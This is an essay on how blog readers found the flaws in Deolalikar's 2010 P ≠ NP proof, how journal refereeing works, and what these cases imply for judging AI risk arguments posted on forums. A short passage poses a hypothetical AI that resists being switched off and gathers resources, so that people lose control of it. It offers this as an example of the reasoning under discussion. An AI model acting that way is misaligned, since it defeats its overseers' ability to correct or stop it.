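# Blog scrutiny and journal acceptance in disputed mathematical proofs, and what they show about checking AI risk arguments

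## The two proof claims and the question they raise

A mathematical claim becomes an accepted theorem once other mathematicians have checked its proof and found it sound. Specialists may check the proof for a journal before publication, or readers may check it in public once it is online. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, claimed to have proved that P ≠ NP, and readers of a few blogs found fatal flaws in the proof within about a week. In 2021 a refereed journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, although leading specialists had said publicly that it contains a gap.

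The comparison also matters for arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe. People who make these arguments have published much of their reasoning on internet forums without prior peer review, so readers without specialist knowledge have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Refereeing and open scrutiny

In refereeing, a journal's editors choose specialists to check a submitted paper before publication. The referees, who are usually anonymous, report to the editors, who then reject the paper, ask for changes or accept it. Readers of the journal normally see the editors' decision but not the referees' reports.

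Open scrutiny is unsolicited public checking of a text by anyone who chooses to read it, on blogs, wikis or forums. Nobody appoints the readers or sets them a deadline, and nobody has to read the text. Their objections and the author's answers stay visible, so people who arrive later can follow the dispute and judge it.

Most people use "peer review" to mean journal refereeing, but Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, an account of the 2010 case, also used it for the blog discussion. The same paper can go through both procedures. Deolalikar said after the blog discussion that he would send a revised version to a journal, and Mochizuki's papers had been online for more than eight years when a journal published them. In the abc case, the two kinds of check gave conflicting results.

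### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The multiplication method taught in school takes roughly n² steps for two n-digit numbers, or about 10,000 for two 100-digit numbers.

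Planning a trip shows the difference between solving a problem and checking a solution. A salesman needs to know whether he can visit every city on a list within the mileage his employer will pay for. If somebody gives him a route, he can check it by adding up the distances, which puts the problem in NP. Finding a route looks much harder. Twenty cities can be visited in more than two billion billion orders, and although there are faster methods than trying them all, nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time.

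Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can quickly solve a problem can use the same method to check an answer. Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some cannot, which is written P ≠ NP. A single polynomial-time method for the salesman's problem would prove P = NP, because computer scientists know how to turn such a method into one for every other problem in NP. Proving P ≠ NP requires ruling out all polynomial-time methods, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

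The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether P = NP. In *Million-dollar problem cracked?*, Brumfiel quotes the complexity theorist Richard Lipton on one consequence if the two are equal, the collapse of the cryptographic systems in daily use.

P versus NP is still open in December 2026. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, while P versus NP concerns computation of every kind. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his field has regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The Oxford researcher Varun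 Kanade, cited in 张's Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), says that P versus NP still calls for new mathematical methods.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about adding whole numbers. Take three positive integers with a + b = c and no prime factor in common. Multiply together the distinct primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime once however often it occurs. Mathematicians call this product the radical, written rad(abc). They then compare it with c by means of a number called the quality of the triple:

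q(a, b, c) = log c / log rad(abc)

The quality is greater than 1 exactly when c is greater than the radical. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the conjecture in 1985. It states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have a quality greater than 1 + ε. *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), uses an equivalent version, which states that only finitely many triples satisfy c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

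In the triple 1 + 8 = 9, 8 is 2³ and 9 is 3², so the only primes involved are 2 and 3, and the radical is 6. The quality is log 9 / log 6, or about 1.23. Martin and Miao point out that this is the smallest triple in which c exceeds the radical. A more typical sum is 3 + 4 = 7, with a radical of 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 and a quality of about 0.52. A quality above 1 requires high powers of small primes among the three numbers, and addition rarely produces them.

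Triples with a quality above 1 are rare, but there are infinitely many of them, which is why the conjecture needs the ε. One infinite family is 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ, where n = 1 gives 1 + 8 = 9. The middle number is always a multiple of 8, and its radical counts the factor 2 only once, so that radical is at most a quarter of the number itself. The prime 3, which comes from 9ⁿ, multiplies this by three, so the radical of the whole triple is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1. This is smaller than c, so every triple in the family has a quality above 1. If the conjecture is true, only finitely many triples, in this family or any other, have a quality above 1.01 or any other fixed number greater than 1.

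Computer searches cannot settle a statement of this kind, because it concerns what happens beyond any finite list of examples, but they do suggest how rare the exceptions are. Sankaran (2026), in *Variants on the abc-Conjecture using Alternative Quality Metrics*, counts only 241 known triples with a quality above 1.4. The highest known quality is about 1.63, for 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵.

Number theorists care about the conjecture because much else would follow from it or from close relatives of it. For example, if somebody proved that no triple has a quality above 2, Fermat's Last Theorem, on which Andrew Wiles spent years, would follow in a few lines for exponents of 6 or more. A solution of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ without common factors would give a triple whose radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so its quality would be greater than n/3. For n of 6 or more, that quality would exceed 2, which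 the bound rules out. Nobody has proved the bound of 2, and Sankaran, writing in June 2026, describes the abc conjecture itself as open.

### What happened to the two claims

Deolalikar emailed his 103-page manuscript to a few leading researchers in early August 2010, and Stephen Cook, who had first formulated the P versus NP problem, called it a "relatively serious claim". A blogger posted it the same evening. According to Science News, a dozen or so top researchers put other projects aside for the next week to examine the paper, and participants left more than 1,000 comments on Lipton's blog. They found several errors and concluded that the approach could not be repaired, but Deolalikar maintained that he had fixed them.

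In August 2012, Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers totaling about 500 pages, in which he claimed to derive the abc conjecture from his new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers* reported at the time that very few other mathematicians fully understood his techniques, and O'Neil objected that even a correct manuscript is not a proof until its author has convinced other mathematicians. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, who had visited Kyoto to discuss the work with him, wrote that the argument has a gap at one inequality, Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory. His own research institute's journal published the papers in March 2021, and a post titled *ABC is Still a Conjecture* appeared on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog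 the same month.

### The question for arguments about AI risk

A conceptual AI risk argument is an argument that advanced AI may cause catastrophe, based mainly on reasoning about goals, incentives and capabilities rather than on experiments or formal proof. For example, suppose a company builds an AI system that plans well over long periods, and gives it the goal of raising a factory's output. The system is more likely to reach that goal if nobody switches it off and if it controls more money and computing power. The same is true of almost any other goal. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources, even though nobody gave it either aim. If it were capable enough to succeed, people could permanently lose control of it.

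Someone who doubts this conclusion can dispute a premise, such as the assumption that such a system would pursue one goal consistently over years, or deny that the conclusion follows from the premises. An experimenter could also test what a real system does when shutting it down would interrupt its task. The result would be a different kind of evidence bearing on the argument, but the argument as it stands does not depend on it.

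Much reasoning of this sort has appeared on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment on posts that no referee has approved. Some people treat the lack of refereeing as a warning sign. A natural reply is to cite the two mathematical cases. Blog readers found fatal flaws in a claimed proof of P ≠ NP in about a week, while a refereed journal published a proof that leading specialists reject. Why, then, should an argument be trusted less because it was posted on a forum instead of published in a journal?

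This reply can be read modestly or ambitiously. The modest reading is that an unrefereed argument may still have been checked seriously, and a refereed one may still be unsound. One good example of each is enough to establish this. The ambitious reading is that forum scrutiny can replace refereeing for conceptual AI risk arguments, so a reader who learns that a forum has discussed an argument at length may trust it about as much as if referees had passed it. This second claim needs considerably more support, and the question is whether the two cases provide it.

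According to Science News, computer scientists usually groan when another claimed proof about P and NP arrives, but they made an exception for Deolalikar because he was a published researcher with new ideas. Cook's early endorsement probably also helped. A defender of forum scrutiny would have to show that a typical argument about AI risk also attracts readers who have the relevant knowledge and will spend days on the details. If an argument draws no objections, that may be because nobody read it carefully rather than because it is sound.

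Mochizuki's papers on the abc conjecture received years of attention from some of the best number theorists in the world, but he and his critics still disagree about whether the proof works. Open scrutiny therefore settled only one of the two proof claims. The defender needs to explain why, and to give reasons to think that arguments about goals and incentives are more like the claim that was settled. Examples from the forums would help, especially ones in which readers found a serious error and the author or other readers came to accept that it was one.

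A fair comparison with refereeing needs more than one journal's decision about one paper, which is weak evidence of how often referees let serious errors through and even weaker evidence of how they would handle an argument outside mathematics. Anyone can look up a blog discussion that refuted a proof years earlier, but a referee who finds a fatal error usually reports it confidentially to the author and the paper does not appear, so outsiders seldom learn that the check worked.

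## How readers online found the flaws in the 2010 P ≠ NP paper

### From a private email to a public wiki

Deolalikar emailed his manuscript to 22 researchers on Friday, August 6, 2010. *Origin of the Buzz* (Friedman, 2010) reproduces the covering note, in which he invited comments and said that he had worked without others' knowledge and had kept technical details to a minimum so that readers could see the overall framework. Both choices probably hurt him, because nobody had tested the argument before it reached the leaders of the field, and readers struggled to tell what some of its steps meant.

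Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist among the 22, recalls in Computational Complexity's *But This One Is Different* (2010) that he skimmed the paper and stopped at a sentence about what the output of a polynomial-time algorithm "must" satisfy. An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a computer can follow. Many failed proofs assume that it has to work in some particular way, when it can ignore the meaning of the problem altogether. Fortnow filed the paper with the other attempts he had received and assumed the matter was over.

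News of the paper appeared on Greg Baker's blog on Saturday, August 7. In *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*, the opening chapter of *People, Problems, and Proofs*, Lipton and Regan (2013) write that someone had leaked the paper against Deolalikar's wishes. But the logician Alasdair Urquhart, quoted in *Who released Deolalikar's proof into the wild?* (ravi, 2010), held that Deolalikar had released it himself by sending it to 22 distinguished people without asking for secrecy.

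The next evening, in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*, Lipton (2010) called the paper a serious effort and asked whether it was correct. Ken Regan, a complexity theorist at the University at Buffalo who helped with the post, had suspected a weakness after about forty minutes of reading. They thought it was too early to judge the paper in the post, so Regan raised his doubt in a comment below it. On Monday the blog's host projected more than 30,000 readers in 24 hours, fifteen times the usual number.

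By Monday evening, *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) listed four objections, each raised by more than one reader. That night several mathematicians and computer scientists, including the Fields medalist Terence Tao, proposed collecting the discussion on a wiki, because there were so many comments that a newcomer could hardly tell which objections still stood. By Tuesday morning there were 205 comments under Lipton's first post and 127 under the second.

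Lipton (2010), in *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP*, also suggested easier results that the new method should yield if it worked, including a new proof of a known theorem in complexity theory. Deolalikar did not take up these suggestions.

### The plan of the proof

A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins k variables or their negations with "or". The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A polynomial-time algorithm can do this when each clause has two variables (2-SAT). When each clause has three or more, the problem is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP. Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm solves k-SAT for some k would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

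Regan outlined Deolalikar's argument by contradiction in a comment on August 8. If P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm solves k-SAT. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved in the 1980s that any such algorithm can be rewritten as a formula in a language called FO(LFP). Deolalikar inferred that the algorithm would build its solutions in small, local steps, so a fairly short description would cover all the solutions together. He then considered random formulas with nine or more variables in each clause. At certain ratios of clauses to variables, their solutions split into a huge number of clusters that are far apart, and he argued that no short description could cover them. If both parts of the argument were correct, P could not equal NP.

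### A logic too weak to capture P

First-order logic, the FO in FO(LFP), is a language for statements about elements and the relations between them, such as "every town has a road to some other town". LFP stands for least fixed point, the result of applying a rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new. For example, the set of towns a driver can reach from Paris starts with Paris alone, and each round adds every town with a road from a town already in the set, until a round adds none. The result is a set of single towns, and logicians call such a fixed point monadic. Other rules produce sets of pairs, such as all pairs (x, y) in which x comes before y on a list.

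The Immerman–Vardi theorem requires the elements to be ordered. Deolalikar could not use a complete order because he relied on locality, which means that a first-order formula can examine only the neighborhood of each element. Two elements are neighbors if some relation holds between them. In a complete order, one of any two elements comes before the other, so all elements are neighbors and locality no longer restricts the formula. He therefore used a successor relation, which links each element only to the next one. This keeps neighborhoods small, and FO(LFP) with a successor relation still captures all of P.

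It does so only because a formula can rebuild the complete order from the successor relation. Immerman explained this in a letter to Deolalikar, which Lipton (2010) published on August 12 in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*. A rule collects the pairs that are one step apart, then those up to two steps apart, then four, then eight, and ten doublings are enough to order 1,000 elements. The rule is not monadic, because it builds a set of pairs, and every stage contains information about the order.

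Deolalikar allowed only monadic fixed points and assumed that no stage of the computation depends on the order of the variables, since their numbering does not affect whether a formula has a solution. Immerman agreed that the final answer does not depend on the order, but said the intermediate steps may.

Deolalikar allowed only monadic fixed points because one can turn a set of pairs or longer tuples into a set of single elements by treating each tuple as one element of a larger structure. But a formula in the larger structure also needs relations that connect each tuple with its members, and those relations bring all the tuples within a few steps of one another, which makes locality useless again. Deolalikar left these relations out, and without them the language cannot express everything in P.

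The logician Anuj Dawar noted in a comment on Lipton's post how little the restricted language can express. It can express 2-SAT but not parity, the question of whether a set has an even number of elements, which a computer can answer by counting. Some very easy problems therefore lie outside the language, so a proof that k-SAT does too is no evidence that k-SAT lies outside P.

Several readers had seen parts of this before Immerman's letter appeared. On August 9 Paul Christiano described the problem with tuples in a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog, and Regan later replied there that this comment had arguably prompted him to start drafting the list of four objections. Thomas Schwentick, whose name is on one of the theorems Deolalikar used, made the same point the next morning. Dawar raised the assumption about order on August 11. Steven Lindell and Albert Atserias had also criticized the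 logic, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian remarked that three specialists seemed to have found the same fault independently. Some of them may have read earlier comments, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than independent reports would be. Still, the paper used Immerman's own theorem, and Lipton and Regan (2010), in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*, knew of nobody who disputed his reading of it.

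Readers checked the objections as well as the proof. David Mix Barrington had passed on Fortnow's doubt about the missing order. He later returned to it with another commenter, and Lipton and Regan noted that the two might have repaired part of the problem.

### Easy formulas with the same solutions as hard ones

Other readers attacked the argument about clusters. Just after midnight on August 9, Cristopher Moore, who works on random k-SAT, asked about the problem k-XORSAT. It replaces the "or" in each clause with "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of its terms are true. Each clause is then a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the elimination method students learn for ordinary equations solves the system in polynomial time.

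Random k-XORSAT formulas have clusters too. Moore wrote under Lipton and Regan's list that mathematicians had proved there are exponentially many clusters, and that the distance between them grows in proportion to the number of variables. Yet k-XORSAT is easy, so clusters alone don't make a problem hard. Moore's second example was coloring a random network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Physicists had calculated that clusters first appear at an average of 4 links per point, but he and Dimitris Achlioptas had proved that a simple algorithm succeeds up to 4.03.

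Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, described the general test behind this objection. If a proof, slightly changed, would also prove something false, it must contain a mistake. A reader can apply this test quickly, without following every page, but it does not locate the faulty step. One commenter asked whether someone shouldn't be able to point to that step directly.

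Deolalikar answered on August 11 that the solutions of k-XORSAT have a short description because the equations are linear, and that 2-SAT never enters the phase with the clusters he needed. Formulas with nine or more variables per clause do enter that phase and have no such linear structure. A commenter replied that this was circular. If k-SAT were in P, its solutions might also have a short description that nobody has discovered. Concluding that none exists because nobody knows of one assumes that k-SAT is hard, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

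Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist then at IBM, went further and questioned whether the solutions of a formula reveal anything about how hard it is. He began with Valiant and Vazirani's method for turning k-SAT formulas into formulas that have a single solution but are still hard. A commenter called harrison objected that this shows only that a hard problem can have a simple set of solutions. Deolalikar needed to show that a complicated set of solutions makes a problem hard. Williams then produced a construction that refutes this claim.

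Take a formula that has a solution, and pick one. For every variable that equals 1 (true) in that solution, swap the variable and its negation throughout the formula. Consider

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

with the solution x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. The variables to swap are x₁ and x₃, which gives

(not x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₃).

Setting all three variables to 0 makes both clauses true. The other solutions carry over in the same way, by changing the first and third values:

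| Solution of the original formula | Matching solution of the new formula |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Both formulas have four solutions, and the distances between solutions are the same in each. For instance, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 differ in all three places, and so do their partners 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0. The same holds for a formula with a million variables, so any clusters in its solutions reappear unchanged in the new formula. Yet an algorithm that only sets every variable to 0 solves the new formula immediately.

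Deolalikar's paper dealt with the slightly different question of whether given values for some of the variables can be extended to a full solution. Lipton and Regan adapted the construction by swapping only the variables without given values.

A month later, a reader still puzzled by this asked in the comments on Lipton (2010), *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar’s “Proof”*, whether there was a trick, since nobody can carry out the swaps without already having a solution. Williams agreed that the construction does not solve k-SAT quickly, but the objection requires only that the easy formulas exist. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, concluded in the same thread that studying the solutions of one formula at a time had "absolutely no hope of succeeding" as a way to prove P ≠ NP.

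### A short description that projection destroys

Deolalikar measured how complicated a set of solutions is by the number of independent parameters needed to describe it, but he never defined what he was counting. A commenter known only as vloodin kept raising this problem from August 12 on. The definition mattered because the k-SAT formula is itself a short description of its solutions. When vloodin asked the physicist Lenka Zdeborova, an expert on the random formulas that Deolalikar had borrowed from physics, she answered that she had no idea what he meant by the number of parameters.

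Tao worked out what the definition would have to be, and on Saturday, August 14, he found that the proof needed two definitions. In the stricter one, which he called "pp", one lists the variables in an order such that the probabilities for each variable's value depend on only a few earlier variables. In the looser one, "ppp", one may first add auxiliary variables, describe the enlarged collection the same way, and then delete the added variables. Mathematicians call this deletion a projection, which is where the extra p comes from.

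An example of the difference is a list of 101 bits chosen at random, subject to the condition that the number of ones is even. The first 100 bits are free, but the last depends on all of them, so a table that gives the last bit for every case needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Changing the order of the bits does not help, but adding a running total that records, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd does. Each total depends only on the previous total and the new bit, and the last bit depends only on the last total, so no table needs more than four rows. The 101 bits are therefore "ppp", but they are not "pp", because deleting the totals brings back the long table.

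The running totals correspond to the notes an algorithm keeps as it works. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could produce random solutions of k-SAT, but its notes would be among the variables, so the solutions would be simple only in the "ppp" sense. The clusters suggest at most that the solutions are not "pp". These two statements are compatible, as they are for the 101 bits, so Deolalikar does not get the contradiction he needed. Tao traced the confusion to pages 99 and 100 of the paper, where Deolalikar wrote of "the variables" without specifying whether he meant the original ones or those of a larger problem. Tao thought that a precise definition would probably have led Deolalikar to the difficulty before he sent the paper to anyone.

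He could have repaired the proof of P ≠ NP by showing that the solutions of k-SAT are not "ppp" either, but vloodin saw no sign that the paper made this any easier. Such an attempt would probably also run into a barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1994. They showed that most familiar kinds of argument cannot prove such results unless common cryptography is much weaker than people believe.

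Good mathematicians have made this kind of mistake before. Henri Lebesgue once wrongly assumed that projecting a set from an important family always gives another set in that family. Lipton and Regan illustrate the point with a six-faced solid that casts an eight-sided shadow.

Tao thought that the earlier objections had helped him reach his own. Immerman's letter led Deolalikar to promise to remove part of the logic from the paper, and readers then looked harder at what remained, especially the undefined property that was supposed to separate easy problems from hard ones. In hindsight, vloodin and Tao considered the fault in the logic repairable, because a short argument that doesn't use the logic shows that polynomial-time algorithms produce only "ppp" distributions. Regan was less willing to call the fault minor, because the proof as written covers only a class smaller than P, and a version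 that covers all of P runs into the gap between "pp" and "ppp". The readers agreed that the proof failed but disagreed about which flaw mattered most.

### Withdrawal without retraction

On August 11, Tao thought that the proof as written was wrong and that a heavily revised version would probably fail without substantial new ideas, but that the general strategy was worth pursuing at a calmer pace. After Immerman's letter, he gave up on the revised version too, and by August 15 Lipton and Regan reported that the community had most probably given up on the strategy as well.

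On August 13 Deolalikar told the original 22 recipients that he had fixed the problems in the logic, and he posted a three-page synopsis. In a footnote he wrote that locality was not the property he needed. Lipton and Regan found that this left Immerman's main point unanswered, because it did not show that the restricted language captures P. Within days Deolalikar took the drafts off his web page and left only the synopsis. On August 17 William Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, published *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010) on Computational Complexity, calling for a retraction or a complete repair by August 26.

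Deolalikar announced on his page that he had fixed every issue and would post the final version after hearing from a journal. A year later, Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim*, reported that Deolalikar still believed in his proof, said that referees were checking it, and would not make it public. By 2013, according to Lipton and Regan, the revision had grown to about 200 pages but, as far as they could tell, contained little new material. Deolalikar had not retracted the claim, no published version had appeared, and his page still carried the same promise. If the referees had reported, their opinions had not become public.

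### Aaronson's bet and his warning signs

Some specialists had reached the right answer without doing any of this work. On August 9, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money if the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Deolalikar its million-dollar prize for the proof. He admitted that he had not studied the paper and did not plan to interrupt his vacation to do so. But people kept emailing him for a verdict, and he wanted to convey how strongly he doubted the proof in a way nobody could call unfair to Deolalikar. The mathematician Gil Kalai called the post nasty anyway, though he later softened his criticism.

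Aaronson stood to win nothing, so the offer made sense only if he thought he was very unlikely to have to pay. Outsiders could learn from it what one well-informed person expected, but he gave them no reasons they could examine. He later apologized for that and set out his reasons in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*.

The most important sign, in his view, is that the author cannot immediately explain why the proof fails for 2-SAT, XORSAT and similar easy problems. He was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this test. A related sign is that the proof takes no account of the known techniques for designing fast algorithms. He also distrusts a paper that proves no weaker results along the way, or that does not contain the field's known results as special cases. Three other signs concern the writing. The paper lacks the usual sequence of lemmas, theorems and proofs, it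 has no clear overview of how it gets past known obstacles, or its author already celebrates in the first draft. The remaining sign is a reliance on descriptive complexity, the branch of logic to which Immerman and Vardi's theorem belongs, where a detail such as the presence of an order can change which problems a language captures.

Deolalikar's paper contained an overview, but Aaronson found that he could not retain what he read there. On August 11, Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, complained that the key section was far from rigorous and that a crucial proposition had no proof. Aaronson, who said he understood little of the details, had also guessed that Deolalikar had misapplied results from descriptive complexity, and Immerman's letter confirmed this.

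These signs help readers decide which proofs to read. A correct proof could show one or two of them, and a reader who relies on them alone cannot say where an incorrect proof goes wrong. They also rest on long experience with failed proofs of a single statement. But readers still need some way to sort proofs. Aaronson warned that they could not keep repeating that week's effort if claims of this quality came several times a year.

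He advised against judging a paper by its author's credentials. Computational Complexity's list of reasons why people had taken this one seriously includes several that have little to do with whether the proof was good: its author's credentials, its length, its professional typesetting and the fact that others were already taking it seriously.

### Whether the paper deserved the attention

Around midnight on August 10, Russell Impagliazzo, one of the most respected complexity theorists, commented under Lipton's post that he was distressed by how much time people were spending on the paper. He saw no original ideas in it and no series of lemmas that would imply the result. In a second comment, he added that similar claims appear all the time and that this one seemed to stand out for social reasons, not technical ones. The text was so ambiguous that readers had to work out what a passage might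 mean and could reject it only after ruling out every possible interpretation. He thought the author should have done that work. He also regretted that Tao and Gowers, who rarely spend time on complexity theory, were spending it on this paper.

An anonymous commenter, "Concerned Citizen", was harsher, accusing the bloggers of enjoying the publicity and asking whether the field wanted such a reaction every week. The commenter thought Deolalikar should have written ten pages of plain mathematics and sent them quietly to a few experts. Lipton and Regan, who reprint most of the comment, decided not to reply because they did not want to disturb a productive technical discussion just below it.

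Tao replied to Impagliazzo that without a common place for discussion, dozens of experts would have heard rumors about the paper and each spent hours privately on the same groundwork. He thought concentrating the discussion had probably reduced the total time spent, although it made that time far more visible. He also expected the field to get better at filtering out future claims, and authors to learn what to expect.

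Tao compared the public discussion with many private readings, while Impagliazzo compared it with leaving the paper alone. Fortnow's first reaction supports Impagliazzo, since he had put the paper aside within minutes and would have spent no more time on it. After the leak, however, not everyone could leave it alone. Razborov wrote that Russian journalists were pestering him about the proof and that he was glad to have Lipton's blog to refer them to. Nobody measured the hours on either side, so Tao's claim that the discussion saved time overall is a plausible guess. As an anonymous commenter pointed out, it also leaves out the work participants would otherwise have done.

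Razborov also agreed with a commenter called "Random", who suspected that many of those still following the discussion were not specialists. People who knew the obstacles to such a proof could glance at the strategy, see that it was flawed and go back to their own research. The number of readers and comments is therefore a poor measure of how much experts checked the proof. Most of the decisive points came from a few people, including Immerman, Dawar, Moore, Williams and Tao, although vloodin's questions show that a reader without a known name could contribute too.

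Lipton and Regan drew mixed lessons three years later. They felt the episode had shown that an open forum can sustain a constructive technical discussion. But they could not report any theorem that a dozen or more researchers had since proved by open discussion, and they concluded that "It is easier to tear potential proofs down than to build them up." They also changed their practice. When someone approached them with a claimed proof of the opposite statement, P = NP, they handled it privately at first and asked for lemmas, careful notation and well under 100 pages. In 2012 they hosted a public debate on whether anyone can build useful quantum computers, this time with two willing participants from the start. The debate led to a paper that refuted one of the debated conjectures in a particular case.

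## What referees and proof-checking programs certify

In 2011 Deolalikar said that referees were checking his revised proof. Other mathematicians would have learned less from their approval than an outsider might expect, because editors disagree about how much of a proof a referee has to check. A proof written in the language Lean gets a much stricter check, because a program verifies every step. But somebody first has to translate the proof into Lean, and people still have to make sure that the statement the program checked is the one they meant to prove.

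### What editors ask for

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) knew of no earlier study of how refereeing works in mathematics when they wrote *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*. In March 2009 they sent a short questionnaire to 27 journal editors, nine each from journals they considered top, middle and lower level, and 13 replied. On a scale of importance from 1 to 5, the editors gave checking correctness an average of 4.5, slightly below judging novelty at 4.7. Of the eleven who answered a question about proofs, six thought the referee should check all proofs in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six admitted to being happy with a referee who checked some.

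The editors gave referees about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper. They guessed that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Editors of top journals put the figure at 61.3%, and those of middling journals at 42.5%. These figures are the impressions of 13 people, and nobody compared them with errors found later, so they cannot be used as an error rate. They do suggest that editors expect many accepted papers to have been checked rather lightly.

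A much larger study supports the same conclusion. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and 100 referees' reports on correctness. Most of the journals were highly ranked, so the study probably gives a more flattering picture of refereeing than a random sample would. Several editors thought that the lowest-ranking journals hardly referee at all.

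Editors at the top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on whether a result is important, and look for somebody to check the proof only if the answer is favorable, as Greiffenhagen (2023) described in an earlier article. A paper may therefore be rejected without anyone having looked for errors. The person who checks the proof is often younger and usually works alone, because editors hesitate to ask two people to do such laborious work. The interviewees said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average, though one said 50 hours was not unusual and another had once spent about six weeks on nothing else.

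### How referees read a proof

Few referees read line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, decide where the difficulty must lie and study that part closely. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from earlier work on the problem that the decisive step had to be there. Referees also read more carefully when a result looks too strong for the method, and skip what seems plausible. Another interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believed the second. Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarizes, found similar habits, and in both studies referees considered the author's reputation.

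The specialists who examined Deolalikar's paper read it in much the same way. Fortnow stopped at one suspicious sentence, and Moore asked whether the method also applied to an easy problem. But a blog has many readers, so one may study what another skips, which can't happen with a journal's single referee.

Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often they reach a step they cannot follow, which they call a gap. Every written proof leaves out routine steps because a complete one would be too long to read, so a gap may be a routine omission or may contain an error. Usually the author supplies the missing detail. Occasionally the author stays convinced and the referee remains unconvinced but cannot point to anything false. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

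Acceptance therefore means that at least one competent person found the proof believable after checking the parts that seemed to matter. The interviewees still valued this, and almost all of them trusted published papers more than papers that were only online. Some journals refuse a paper that relies on unpublished results. But the interviewees held the author mainly responsible for errors, and one editor said the author was 100% responsible and the referee 85%. They expected serious mistakes to surface later, when other people tried to use the result. Authors often find the mistakes themselves. One author had to withdraw a paper that the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* had already accepted, after noticing a fatal mistake in the page proofs that the referee had missed.

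Referees in mathematics seem to agree with each other more than referees in other fields. Geist and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematical conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. The comparison is suggestive, but the scores measure agreement on whether to accept or reject a paper. Computer science conferences accept reports from referees who say they did not check the details, so two referees can agree on a paper without either having checked the proof in detail.

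### The gap in Wiles's proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof in three days of lectures. Two referees then spent the summer working through it and emailed Wiles questions every day. One of them, Nick Katz, had attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof and noticed nothing wrong.

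Wiles answered most of the questions easily. According to Anthropic, one question exposed a critical gap about two months into the checking. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would repair the proof, which he published in May 1995.

Katz heard the flawed step in a lecture and let it pass, but found the flaw when he had to check that each step worked. This is the best argument for refereeing, since a reader who has agreed to report on a whole paper cannot skip to the parts that interest him. Finding the flaw also required an author who kept answering questions and admitted that he had no answer to this one. The case shows what refereeing can do for a famous theorem, but it is weak evidence of what refereeing does for ordinary ones, because most papers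 get nothing close to a summer of two specialists' time.

### Proofs that referees could not certify and proofs they should not have passed

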